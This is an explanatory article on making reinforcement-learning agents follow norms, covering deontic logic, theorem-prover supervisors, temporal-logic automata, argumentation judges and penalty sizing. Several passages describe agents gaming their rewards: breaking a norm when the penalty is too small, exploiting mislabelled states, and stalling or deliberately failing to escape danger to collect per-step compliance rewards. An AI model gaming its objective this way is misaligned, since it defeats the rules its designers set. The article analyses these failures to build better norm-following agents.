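# How reinforcement learning agents are made to follow norms, and how they find out what the norms are

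## Reinforcement learning, norms and the two meanings of norm detection

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Norms are rules of conduct that hold in a community. They may be legal (stop at a red light), social (join the back of the queue) or ethical (help an injured person). An agent that maximises reward will break a norm whenever doing so earns it more reward. Researchers have therefore built agents that respect norms while they pursue a task, and agents that work out for themselves which norms hold around them.

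The study of norms in computing grew out of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, which computer scientists took from philosophy and law. In the 2000s, researchers combined it with work on multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs interact. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defined the new field as the intersection of the two. Reinforcement learning came later. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) proposed it as a general setting for ethical choice, and the literature has grown steadily since. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews 62 papers, selected from 605 hits in a search of seven databases for work published before January 2024.

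### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a function that assigns a reward to each such step. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

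Suppose a hospital delivery robot earns 20 for delivering its parcel and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting (γ = 1). The route through a quiet ward takes 4 steps, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16. The route around the ward takes 8 steps, for a return of 12. The robot cannot turn back once it has chosen a route. A norm forbids entering the ward, but the reward does not reflect it, so the robot's best policy is to break the norm on every trip, gaining 4 each time.

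The robot does not start out with these totals and has to estimate them. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects from taking that action there and then following its policy. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, improves the estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

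Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot takes the ward route. The last step earns −1 + 20 = 19, so its value moves from 0 to 9.5. Each of the three earlier steps earns −1 and leads to a state whose best estimate is still 0, so its value drops to −0.5. On the second trip, the third step leads to a state now worth 9.5, so its target is −1 + 9.5 = 8.5 and its value rises from −0.5 to 4. Over repeated trips, the delivery reward raises the values of earlier and earlier steps, back to the first. If the robot tries both routes often enough, the Q-values at the starting point settle at 16 for the ward and 12 for the way around. A table can hold the Q-values for a problem this small, but in large problems a neural network estimates them.

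People state norms in words like "ward" and "patient", but the states of a Markov decision process may be only numbers or camera pixels. A labelled Markov decision process adds a labelling function, which maps each state to the set of facts true there. For the robot, it labels the floor-plan cells inside the ward "in the ward". Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, concede that a ready-made labelling function is a strong assumption for many real problems, and suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection from images, could supply it. Labels on states alone also miss norms about actions. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who must stop at a red light. The state "at a red light" is neither compliant nor in violation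 until the driver acts, so the labels have to cover actions as well.

### Kinds of norm

Deontic logic writes O(p) for "p is obligatory" and F(p) for "p is forbidden". A prohibition is an obligation of the opposite, so F(p) means the same as O(not p). Most norms are conditional: O(p | q) says that p is obligatory when q holds. Many also have a temporal side, with a trigger that brings them into force and a deadline that ends them. The main kinds look like this in the hospital:

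| Kind of norm | Example for the robot | Broken when |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Do not enter the ward | The robot enters the ward |
| Conditional obligation | When a bed is crossing the corridor, stop | A bed is crossing and the robot keeps moving |
| Maintenance obligation | From lights-out until morning, keep the loudspeaker off | The loudspeaker is on at any step in that period |
| Achievement obligation | After collecting a blood sample, bring it to the laboratory before noon | Noon comes and the sample has not arrived |
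| Permission as exception | The robot may enter the ward with emergency drugs | Never |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | If the robot has entered the ward without permission, it must leave by the nearest door | It has entered and heads anywhere else |
| Constitutive norm | At night, the corridor beside the ward counts as part of the ward | Never |

The two temporal kinds differ in how often and when they can be violated. The robot can break the loudspeaker rule many times in one night, because the duty continues after each lapse. It can break the blood-sample rule only once, at the deadline, and no single earlier state shows whether it will. Detecting that violation requires a memory of what has happened since the trigger. A common way to provide this memory is to write the violation as a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "next" and "until".

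An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a rule that would otherwise apply, and this is the kind that matters for building agents. As Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni note, nobody can violate a permission. A permission instead changes when other norms can be violated. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls a norm active when its condition holds and defeated when an exception applies. Only an active, undefeated norm can be violated. On this reading, a robot that carries emergency drugs through the ward does not comply with the prohibition, but it commits no violation. A rival reading is that the robot does commit a violation, but as the lesser evil. A designer has to choose one reading, because the two give different violation counts for the same behaviour.

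Everything in the table except the last row is a regulative norm, which governs behaviour. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. The philosopher John Searle described them as building institutional facts out of brute ones. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item and leaving the shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. A prohibition on stealing can't be applied to observed behaviour without a rule of this sort. In much the same way, somebody has to label the floor cells that make up "the ward" in a labelled Markov decision process before a prohibition on entering it can apply.

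Contrary-to-duty obligations apply only when another norm has been broken. Philosophers have worried about them at least since Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paper, but they are common in ordinary regulations. In an example from the research news site AIhub, a driver must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the car behind breaks this rule by coming closer, the driver should slow down to open up more space ahead.

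### Why a norm is neither a constraint nor a reward

One way to enforce a prohibition is to make it impossible to violate. The programmer deletes every action that leads into the ward, so the robot has to take the 8-step route. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have refined this idea into shielding, in which a separate component either offers the agent only safe actions or overrides the unsafe ones it picks.

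A norm differs from a wall in that an agent can violate it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a simulated world. Walls block an agent's movement, but a step that violates the community's norm succeeds and then draws a public sanction, a response that marks the behaviour as disapproved. A newcomer therefore cannot learn which steps are permitted by finding out which are possible.

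The difference matters once a violation has happened or can't be avoided. If a porter pushes the robot into the ward, or a burst pipe closes the other corridor, a rule that only forbids being in the ward has already failed, and it doesn't rank what the robot might do next. It treats leaving by the nearest door and circling the beds all night as equally bad. A contrary-to-duty obligation can distinguish the two, but only in a system that represents the violation and keeps operating. Conflicts between norms also require such a system. If one norm requires the robot to bring a drug to a patient and another bars it from the only corridor, every available action violates a norm, and the designer needs a way to specify which violation is worse.

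Another argument comes from the nature of rules. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, warn against building norms into a system so firmly that agents cannot depart from them, because norms are general directives that cannot cover every case, and complying with them sometimes serves nobody. This is persuasive for rules with many unforeseen exceptions, but much less so for rules with hardly any. For example, a hospital that never wants a robot in its operating theatre should lock the door. The choice between a norm and a constraint depends on how much the designer trusts the rule as written, compared with the agent's judgement about when to depart from it.

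Norms differ from rewards in another way. More of one reward can make up for less of another, whereas a norm divides behaviour into allowed and forbidden without setting how much a violation counts against other rewards. Li and colleagues' reward function separates the two. It is the task reward minus λω, where ω is 1 if the agent has just been sanctioned and 0 otherwise, and λ is a positive number. The norm determines ω, but the modeller has to choose λ, because even someone who knew the norm perfectly would not know what λ should be.

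Alcaraz thinks it matters if the two get mixed, and criticises an earlier framework of his own on this ground. The framework turned moral judgements into scores and weighed them against success at the task. He finds this acceptable for ethical values, where compromise is normal, but problematic for norms, where compliance is an obligation rather than a preference. The objection has force, but a reinforcement learning agent responds only to numbers and to the list of actions open to it, so a norm has to affect it through one or the other. Using numbers has a precedent in deontic logic. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson analysed an obligation as a condition for violation tied to a sanction, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use the same form with a number as the sanction.

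### Identifying norms and detecting violations

He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) write in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* that a software agent capable of handling norms must be able to identify existing norms, detect when someone violates them, and plan its own conduct, either complying with a norm or breaking it with an understanding of the likely consequences.

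Researchers use "norm detection" for both of the first two jobs. In 2008, Boella and his co-authors reported a definition that participants in a workshop had agreed on after four days of discussion. It uses the verb "detect" both for norms and for their violation and fulfilment. In *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems*, Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2012) use the term for the discovery of unknown norms, in which a visiting agent learns the locals' rules by going through log files, interacting with the locals and watching them. In a study by He and colleagues, three language models were asked whether the characters in 80 short household stories had broken any of ten norms, all listed in the prompt. This tests whether the models can recognise violations, but in places the paper describes it as measuring "norm identification capability" and "norm detection ability".

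Norm identification takes evidence such as behaviour, sanctions or text and produces a norm, while violation detection takes a norm and a course of events and produces a verdict. An agent can have either the norm or the verdict without the other. The language models in He and colleagues' experiment had the norms but lacked verdicts on whether events violated them. In NormGym, the environment immediately flags every violation by any agent but never provides the rule, so a newcomer has the verdicts without the norms.

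A failure at either job can produce the same behavior. If the delivery robot cuts through the ward, it may never have learned the prohibition, or it may have learned it but have a floor plan that doesn't label the ward's new extension. Better evidence about the norm would fix the first problem, and a better map would fix the second. Li and colleagues include a condition that helps to tell such cases apart. They give the model the hidden norm, so any remaining errors cannot come from a failure to identify it.

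In practice, detecting violations and inferring norms also depend on each other. An observer might see nine robots go around the ward and a tenth go through it. There may be a norm against entering the ward, which the tenth robot broke, or there may be no norm and the nine robots had errands on the far side. The observer needs to know the norm to count the tenth trip as a violation, but it has to decide how to treat that trip in order to infer the norm. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) encounters this problem. Its basic method infers norms from other agents' actions and cannot learn them when violations occur, so the paper adds an extension that tolerates violations.

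Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) observe in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* that much research avoids the problem by giving the agent its norms. Oren and Meneguzzi list the assumptions that tend to come with this approach: designers fix the norms in advance, newcomers learn the complete set at once, and everyone is aware of them. These assumptions fit traffic law fairly well, but a robot in its first week on an unfamiliar ward has no list of the norms there.

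Abel and colleagues centred their 2016 proposal on an agent that does not know what is right. They objected that earlier rule-based systems needed their principles in advance and could not reason about anything those principles left out. They instead used a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see part of the state and must infer it from observations. The hidden part includes the true ethical utility function, which scores how good each action is.

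They illustrate it with a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death, taken from Stuart Armstrong. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Baking a cake is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second. Killing three people is worth 0 under the first and 3 under the second. The expected value is therefore 0.5 for baking straight away and 1.5 for killing straight away. Asking a companion and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The best policy is therefore to ask, even though the agent has no rule requiring it to do so.

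The example works because asking carries no penalty and the answer is always right. In the second problem, a robot must decide whether to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. Asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, and the robot asks only if there is a fire. In both problems the agent learns a utility function, as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. A utility function can rank killing below baking, but it does not by itself mark any act as a violation, so it provides nothing to trigger a contrary-to-duty obligation. The proposal addresses uncertainty about what is right, but leaves out much of the structure that deontic logicians had spent decades describing.

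### Letting the norm bear on choice

An agent can know a norm and notice violations of it without changing what it does. At the start of its trip, the delivery robot has a Q-value of 16 for going through the ward and 12 for the alternative. It could store the prohibition, label the ward correctly and log every breach, and it would still go through the ward because that action has the higher Q-value. To follow the norm, the robot also needs a mechanism that uses its judgement of which actions violate the norm when it chooses what to do.

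Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the papers in their review by the part of the learning system that the designers changed. They list 22 under the reward function, 8 under the policy, 3 under the value function and 2 under the objective that the network optimises, with a few papers in more than one group. The reward is a convenient choice because a designer can alter r in the Q-learning update and leave the rest of the algorithm as it was. Its popularity is weak evidence that changing the reward works best, because the review found few direct comparisons between ways of connecting a norm to an agent's choices. Research teams seldom shared test environments and generally compared their systems with baselines with no ethical component.

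## Detecting violations when the norms are given

A system has to detect a violation before it can subtract a penalty for it. For the delivery robot, this can be as simple as checking whether it is in the ward. Detection is harder when the prohibition depends on an exception, a deadline or a definition, or when several parties disagree about whether it applies. Researchers have built detectors for these cases using theorem provers, automata and formal models of argument. In each case, a designer writes down the norms beforehand.

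### Proving that an action violates a norm

The normative supervisor is a module that Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori first attached to a reinforcement learning agent in 2021. According to Neufeld's *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), it can either recommend actions, by removing the forbidden ones from the agent's list, or judge an action that the agent has chosen. To judge that action, it needs the labels of the current state, the action itself and the norms.

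One translator turns the labels into facts, and another turns the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that evidence to the contrary can block a conclusion. The logic has strict rules (→), which hold without exception, and defeasible rules (⇒), which yield their conclusion unless something blocks it. It also has defeaters (⇝), which can block a conclusion but never establish one. Where rules conflict, a superiority relation ranks them. The ward prohibition and its exception for emergency drugs become two rules, in which the letter O marks a conclusion about what is obligatory:

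r1: ⇒O ¬ward

r2: emergency_drugs ⇝O ward

SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, then works out which obligations hold. It can derive the prohibition only if a rule supporting it has all its conditions met and the opposite does not follow from facts and strict rules alone. Every rule for the opposite must also have an unmet condition or be overridden by a higher-ranked rule. On an ordinary trip the robot carries no emergency drugs, so r2 has an unmet condition and the prohibition is provable. When the robot carries them, r2 applies and no rule outranks it, so the proof fails. If the hospital added a quarantine rule ranked above r2, a quarantine would restore the prohibition even for emergency drugs. SPINdle's running time is proportional to the size of the set of facts and rules.

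Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used this method to train an agent on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points. The agent received a penalty whenever the prover could derive that its action was forbidden. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and constitutive norms added that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the prover had to derive the ban on eating blue ghosts. The trained agent ate 0.142 ghosts per game, against 0.851 for an agent trained without norms. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the figure returned to 0.851. The detector therefore handled both the chain of definitions and the permission, but the permission was unconditional, which is an easier test than an exception that applies only on some occasions.

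This version of the judge could determine only whether an action was forbidden, which isn't enough for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows the failure in a game called the Travelling Merchant. The agent gathers wood and ore on its way to a market, and bandits attack it in dangerous areas. A "pacifist" set of norms forbids entering those areas and requires a merchant under attack there to negotiate, where unloading one's goods counts as negotiating. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area, where it is in violation whatever it does. Fighting and unloading therefore drew the same penalty, and the trained agent fought because that let it keep its goods.

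The yes-or-no test also worked poorly with definitions. Suppose that singing to the bandits counts as negotiating, as unloading does. The merchant can then meet its obligation to negotiate by doing either. But to identify the forbidden actions, the older translation had to turn that obligation into separate duties to sing and to unload. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, these duties conflict, even though the original norms do not.

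Neufeld fixed this by explicitly defining a violation as something the prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be true. The method now adds the chosen action to the facts and runs the prover once, and a short algorithm counts the statements that meet the definition. A merchant who fights has two violations, being in the dangerous area and failing to negotiate, while one who unloads or sings has only the first. When these counts were used to choose between otherwise equally bad actions, the trained merchant unloaded. Similarly, a robot in the ward without permission has one violation if it heads for the nearest door and two if it circles the beds.

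The count gives every violation the same weight, so a loudspeaker left on at night adds as much to it as a blocked hospital bed. Neufeld mentions weighted violations as a possible extension. Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, but the verdict depends only on the labels and the action, so the designer can compute it in advance for every combination and store the answers. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 500 training episodes from about 733 milliseconds to 3.3 milliseconds. It will not save time on every problem, because each additional label that the norms mention doubles the number of combinations, and twenty labels give more than a million for each action.

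The supervisor has no memory and checks each state and action in isolation. This is enough to detect violations of the ward prohibition but not of the blood-sample rule. Neufeld lists temporal obligations as something the supervisor cannot handle.

### Compiling a violation into an automaton

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is designed to express facts about sequences. An LTLf formula is true or false of a whole trace, which is a finite record of the labels at each step. The formula ◇p means that p is true at some step, □p means that p is true at every step, and p U q means that q is true at some step and p is true at every step before that step.

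The formula □¬ward, "never in the ward", does not express the ward norm as an obligation. It describes what happens, so it is false of any trace in which the robot enters. The obligation is still in force on such a trace, which is why the entry counts as a violation. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore accepts that no LTLf formula faithfully expresses an obligation. A formula can express only the conditions under which an agent complies with the norm or violates it. Something outside the formula has to make violation bad, and in this system the attached penalty does so. Using separate formulas for violations also makes conflicting norms manageable. "Always p and always not p" is false of every trace, but a system can check two violation formulas separately and report which of them came true.

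That still leaves a choice between describing compliance and describing violation. The restraining bolt, the safety technique that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapted, gives the agent a reward for satisfying a formula. A compliance formula for a conditional norm has the form □(β → α), "whenever β, then α", and it is true as long as β has not occurred. The agent therefore collects the reward at every step at which the norm is not in force. In the paper's example, a merchant is forbidden to take wood from trees. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward per step has to exceed 103.1 before obeying the norm yields a higher return than taking the wood. But with any reward above 60.0, the merchant gets a still higher return by standing in a dangerous area, failing to escape fifteen times and collecting the reward throughout for not touching a tree. No reward therefore makes obeying the norm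 better than both alternatives. A violation specification avoids the problem because it gives no reward or penalty until the norm is broken, so the agent gains nothing by stalling.

The main kinds of norm have short formulas. In the table, α is what the norm requires, β is its trigger and δ is its deadline.

| Norm | Violation specification | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation: α whenever β | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | A bed is crossing and the robot has not stopped |
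| Maintenance obligation: from β until δ, keep α true | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After lights-out, the loudspeaker is on and morning has not come in between |
| Achievement obligation: after β, bring about α before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After the robot collects the sample, noon comes with no delivery |

The formulas settle some borderline cases that the English wording leaves open. A sample that arrives at the step labelled "noon" is late, because the formula requires delivery before that step. If the trace ends at half past eleven with the sample still on board, there is no violation, because the deadline never occurs in the trace.

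Software then compiles each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, including one initial state and some final ones, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and set of labels read. The automaton is in a final state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. The ward prohibition has the specification ◇ward, and its automaton has two states, "clear" (initial) and "violated" (final). Reading the label "ward" moves it from clear to violated. No transition leads back, because once the robot has been in the ward, the formula stays satisfied.

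Suppose that the second and third steps of the robot's four-step route lie inside the ward. The system charges a penalty each time the automaton's transition ends in a final state:

| Step | Label read | Original automaton | Automaton with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | clear | clear |
| 2 | ward | violated, penalty | violated, penalty, then back to clear |
| 3 | ward | violated, penalty | violated, penalty, then back to clear |
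| 4 | none | violated, penalty | clear |

Without a reset, the robot keeps receiving penalties after it has left the ward, at step 4 and every later step. The penalties are the same whether it stays in the ward, leaves or returns. Resetting the automaton ends the penalties when the violation ends and lets the detector register the next violation.

The state the automaton should return to after a violation depends on the kind of norm. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan return it to its initial state after a breach of a punctual or achievement obligation, and to its previous state after a breach of a maintenance obligation. If the robot's loudspeaker came on at two in the morning and again at three, an automaton that had returned to its initial state after the first breach would be waiting for the next lights-out and would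 miss the second. After a missed noon deadline for the blood sample, however, the automaton should return to its initial state, because if it went back to "sample outstanding" it would count the same missed deadline again the next day.

The agent also has to know what state each automaton is in. At ten to twelve, what the robot can expect from the same spot in the corridor depends on whether it still has to deliver a sample to the laboratory. The agent therefore learns over combinations of an environment state and one state from every automaton. A floor plan of 200 cells, with two automaton states for the ward norm and three each for the loudspeaker and the blood sample, gives 200 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 3,600 combinations. The robot can reach at most 200 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 800 of them, because the reset keeps each automaton from resting in its final state. Each further temporal norm of this size still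 doubles the total, and with ten such norms it would exceed 200,000. The deep-learning version by Neufeld and colleagues is meant for problems with very many states. Compiling the formula can also be a problem, because in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, but Neufeld and colleagues find that it stays manageable for most norms.

Each norm has its own automaton, so the output shows which norm the agent broke, whereas the supervisor's count gives only a total. Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment. The merchant's duty under attack becomes ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), and a merchant who fights triggers both this automaton and the one for entering the area.

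To express a permission, the designer writes an exception specification, such as ◇(emergency_drugs ∧ ward), and attaches a positive reward that cancels the penalty. In one of the merchant experiments, the reward was 88.1 and the penalty was −88.1. The robot with the drugs thus behaves as it would under the supervisor, but the automata record a violation and an exception where the supervisor records nothing. Anyone comparing violation counts across the two systems needs to correct for this.

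The automata also don't reason about definitions. In the theorem-proving version, the merchant had to negotiate, and a separate rule established that unloading counts as negotiating. In the automaton version, the norm requires unloading because the designer has made that inference by hand. This is easy for one rule, but in a legal code with many layers of definitions, whoever writes the formulas would have to do much of the interpretation.

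### Letting arguments decide whether a norm applies

In the cases so far, a single author has written the norms and ranked the exceptions. But a robotaxi's conduct concerns the taxi company, the police and the passengers, who may disagree about which circumstances excuse a violation. Several systems handle such disagreements with abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It treats arguments as points in a graph and attacks as arrows between them. A common way to settle the dispute is to compute a set of accepted arguments called the grounded extension. The procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards the arguments those attack, and repeats with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. An argument that is attacked can still be accepted once all its attackers have been discarded.

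AJAR is an earlier framework, which Alcaraz now criticises for mixing moral scores with task rewards. It gives each moral value its own judge. After each action, the judge takes the arguments that the new state activates and computes their grounded extension to find which ones survive. It then divides the number of surviving arguments in favour by the number of all surviving arguments for or against, and returns ½ if there are none. Under environmental sustainability, for instance, "high gas emissions" counts against the agent unless "not often activated" defeats it. If two arguments for and one against survive, the score is 0.67. The score gives a degree of merit but does not mark the point at which a norm has been broken.

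Jiminy, an architecture by Liao and colleagues, deals with norms proper. It gives each stakeholder an "avatar", a set of rules that builds arguments on the stakeholder's behalf. In a smart home, the avatars might represent the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Jiminy first checks whether the arguments, taken together, settle what the agent may do. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms. If that fails too, it applies rules about whose view prevails in the current context. It outputs a set of permissible actions before the agent acts. Alcaraz thinks planning ahead like this is unrealistic where chance plays a large part and the agent can observe only some of its surroundings.

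His own system, π-NoCCHIO, keeps the avatars but uses them to judge the state an action has led to. In his example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park, and the norm forbids stopping on the road.

1. Each avatar builds the arguments that fit the facts. The company's avatar contributes "the vehicle is a taxi", which attacks the norm, since taxis may stop briefly for customers. The police avatar contributes "there is a parking spot near", which attacks the company's argument.
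2. The judge merges the arguments and the attacks into one graph.
3. It computes the grounded extension. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so it is in. It defeats the taxi argument, and with its only attacker gone, the norm is in as well.
4. The norm applies and the taxi has stopped, so the judge returns −1. Had the taxi complied, or had the norm dropped out at step 3, it would have returned 0.

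If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If it is still unsettled whether the norm applies, the judge treats it as not applying, so the agent is not penalized.

The graph makes it easy to see the reasons for a verdict, and a designer can add a stakeholder without rewriting the others' rules. But the outcome depends on which exceptions each avatar's author thought to include. If the police avatar's author had forgotten about car parks, the company's exception would have stood and the taxi would have been allowed to block the road. Alcaraz acknowledges that writing down every exception, and every exception to an exception, is laborious. The supervisor's rules have the same problem, although the parties to a dispute don't write their own exemptions there.

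### When the labels are wrong

All of these detectors reason from labels without checking them against the world, so if the label "ward" is wrong, a proof that the robot is in violation may be wrong too. Alcaraz lists several sources of labels. A designer can write conditions by hand, such as "speeding" for any speed above the limit, or write functions that count the cars nearby. A classifier or a language model can also extract labels from images and text, but this takes more computing. Handwritten conditions can contain mistakes. Neufeld and colleagues suggest image recognition as a source of labels, but it always has some rate of error.

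Labeling errors can change which route the robot takes. Its return before penalties is 16 through the ward and 12 around it, and each detected violation subtracts 3. With correct labels, the ward route has two violations and is worth 16 − 6 = 10, so the robot goes around. If one of the two ward cells is in a new extension that is missing from the map, the detector finds only one violation. The ward route is then worth 13, and the robot takes it on every trip. If the ward is mapped correctly but one cell on the route around it is mislabeled "ward", the detector reports a violation that did not occur. That route is then worth 12 − 3 = 9, less than the 10 for the ward route, so the robot again goes through the ward.

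Random false alarms also push the robot toward the ward, because the compliant detour is longer and gives them more chances to occur. If the detector catches every real violation but also raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the other steps, the ward route averages 2 + 2f reported violations and the detour averages 8f. At a penalty of 3, the robot prefers the ward once f exceeds one in nine. A larger penalty raises this threshold, but never above one in three. Beyond that rate, the detour collects more reported violations than the ward route, so no penalty, however large, will make the robot take the detour.

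A missing label can hide a violation or produce a false one, because the supervisor treats any fact without a label as false. If "ward" is missing, a breach of the prohibition goes unnoticed. If "emergency drugs" is missing, the exception fails and a permitted trip is penalized. In an automaton, the effect of a single error can last for hours. If the label "morning" is missing, the duty of silence stays in force and the robot is penalized for using its loudspeaker all day. In the argumentation graph, one miscounted car park can reverse the verdict on the taxi.

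A label can also be accurate when the agent chooses a move but wrong by the time the move takes effect. When the supervisor both judged Neufeld's Pac-Man agent in training and filtered its actions afterwards, the agent still ate one ghost in 1,000 games. It ran into the ghost just as it swallowed the pellet that makes ghosts scared and edible. The rules counted moving into a scared ghost's cell as eating it, but the ghost was not yet scared when the agent chose its move.

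Some of these errors will survive an audit. When an agent's action looks wrong, Neufeld proposes running the supervisor again on that state. If it finds no violation, she suspects that either the way the problem was noticed is faulty, or the norms or their implementation are too permissive. A wrong label would give the same result, because the second run starts from the same labels as the first. To catch it, the auditor needs another source of information about where the robot was. Classifiers that learn to recognise violations directly from examples don't need handwritten labels, but they make errors of their own.

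## Penalties subtracted from the reward

Once a detector reports a violation, a designer can make the report count by subtracting a number from the reward. At each step the agent receives

R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

Here R is the task reward, and the sum runs over the norms the agent has just violated, each with its own positive penalty rᵢ. If the agent breaks no norm in a step, it earns R. R′ replaces r in the Q-learning update, so over repeated trips the effect of a penalty spreads back to earlier steps, as the effect of the delivery reward does.

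### How large the penalty has to be

The delivery robot's return is 16 if it goes through the ward and 12 if it goes around. If the detector reports one violation per trip through the ward, a penalty of p lowers the return for that route to 16 − p, and the robot goes around once p exceeds 4. If the detector reports a violation in each of the two ward cells, the return falls to 16 − 2p, and the robot goes around once p exceeds 2, although the norm is the same.

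On this map, the robot goes around and earns 12 whenever the penalty is above the threshold, whether it is 5 or 500. Neufeld and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the penalty for eating ghosts in Pac-Man. Violations and score both fell, then levelled off.

The threshold depends on the building as well as the norm. If repairs lengthen the way around from 8 steps to 14, its return drops to 6 and the ward's advantage grows from 4 to 10. A penalty of 5 per trip is then no longer enough, and the robot goes back to using the ward. The robot will break the norm whenever doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away. Because Q-values are averages, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 30 counts the same as a certain penalty of 3.

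Discounting weakens penalties that arrive later. A penalty p that is k steps away lowers the present value of an action by γᵏp. Suppose the robot is carrying a blood sample and could gain 4 extra reward immediately by running another errand, which would make it miss the noon deadline. With γ = 0.9 and noon 10 steps away, the penalty has to exceed 4 / 0.9¹⁰, or about 11.5, to make the robot skip the errand. With noon 50 steps away, it has to exceed about 776. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers that last figure to about 6.6.

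Even the ward prohibition needs a larger penalty when γ is 0.9. The penalties come early in the trip, but the way around delays the delivery reward by four steps, which makes the ward more attractive. From the starting point, the ward route is worth 11.14 before penalties and the way around is worth 3.87. The penalties for the two ward cells subtract 0.9p and 0.81p, so the threshold rises from 2 to about 4.25.

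With discounting, the agent also gives later violations less weight. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the discounted count of violations, which can differ greatly from the actual number. At γ = 0.9, one violation now adds more to the discounted count than a violation at every step from the fiftieth onward, for ever.

### Restraining bolts

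The normative systems that use this penalty developed from a method that rewards good behaviour. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes this method, the restraining bolt, which is named after a device in Star Wars that owners attach to droids to limit what they can do. A restraining bolt pairs temporal-logic formulas with rewards, which the agent receives in addition to the rewards from its task.

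The agent and the bolt can observe different things. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can detect where the items and people are, but it can't tell the guests apart or remember who has had what. The bolt has that information, and its formula requires that everyone get exactly one drink and one snack and that minors get no alcohol. The robot receives only the extra reward and the current state of the automaton compiled from the formula. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this is enough to learn a policy that is optimal for the combined rewards, because future rewards from the bolt depend on the past only through the automaton's state.

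This separation lets a designer attach the same bolt to different agents. In the arcade game Breakout, the bolt required players to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only bounce the ball with its paddle, while another could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule. The first took an hour of training, and the second took five minutes on a slightly larger wall. The serving robot learned its rule after about a minute of simulation with two guests at the party. These runs show that the method can work, but they show little about how reliably it does, because the experimenters chose the time limits so that training would always find a policy that met the specification. The runs also do not guarantee that an agent will satisfy its bolt during training or afterwards.

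### Why rewarding compliance encourages delay

The formulas in those tests described tasks, and the experimenters ended an episode as soon as the agent satisfied the formula, so the agent had nothing to gain by prolonging the episode. By contrast, a bolt that rewards obedience to a prohibition gives a reward at every step until the agent violates the prohibition.

Suppose an agent can either continue its job, which is worth V from its current state, or waste one step first. Wasting the step earns the compliance reward r and leaves the agent with the same prospects one step later, for a total of r + γV. The agent therefore does better by delaying whenever r is larger than (1 − γ)V.

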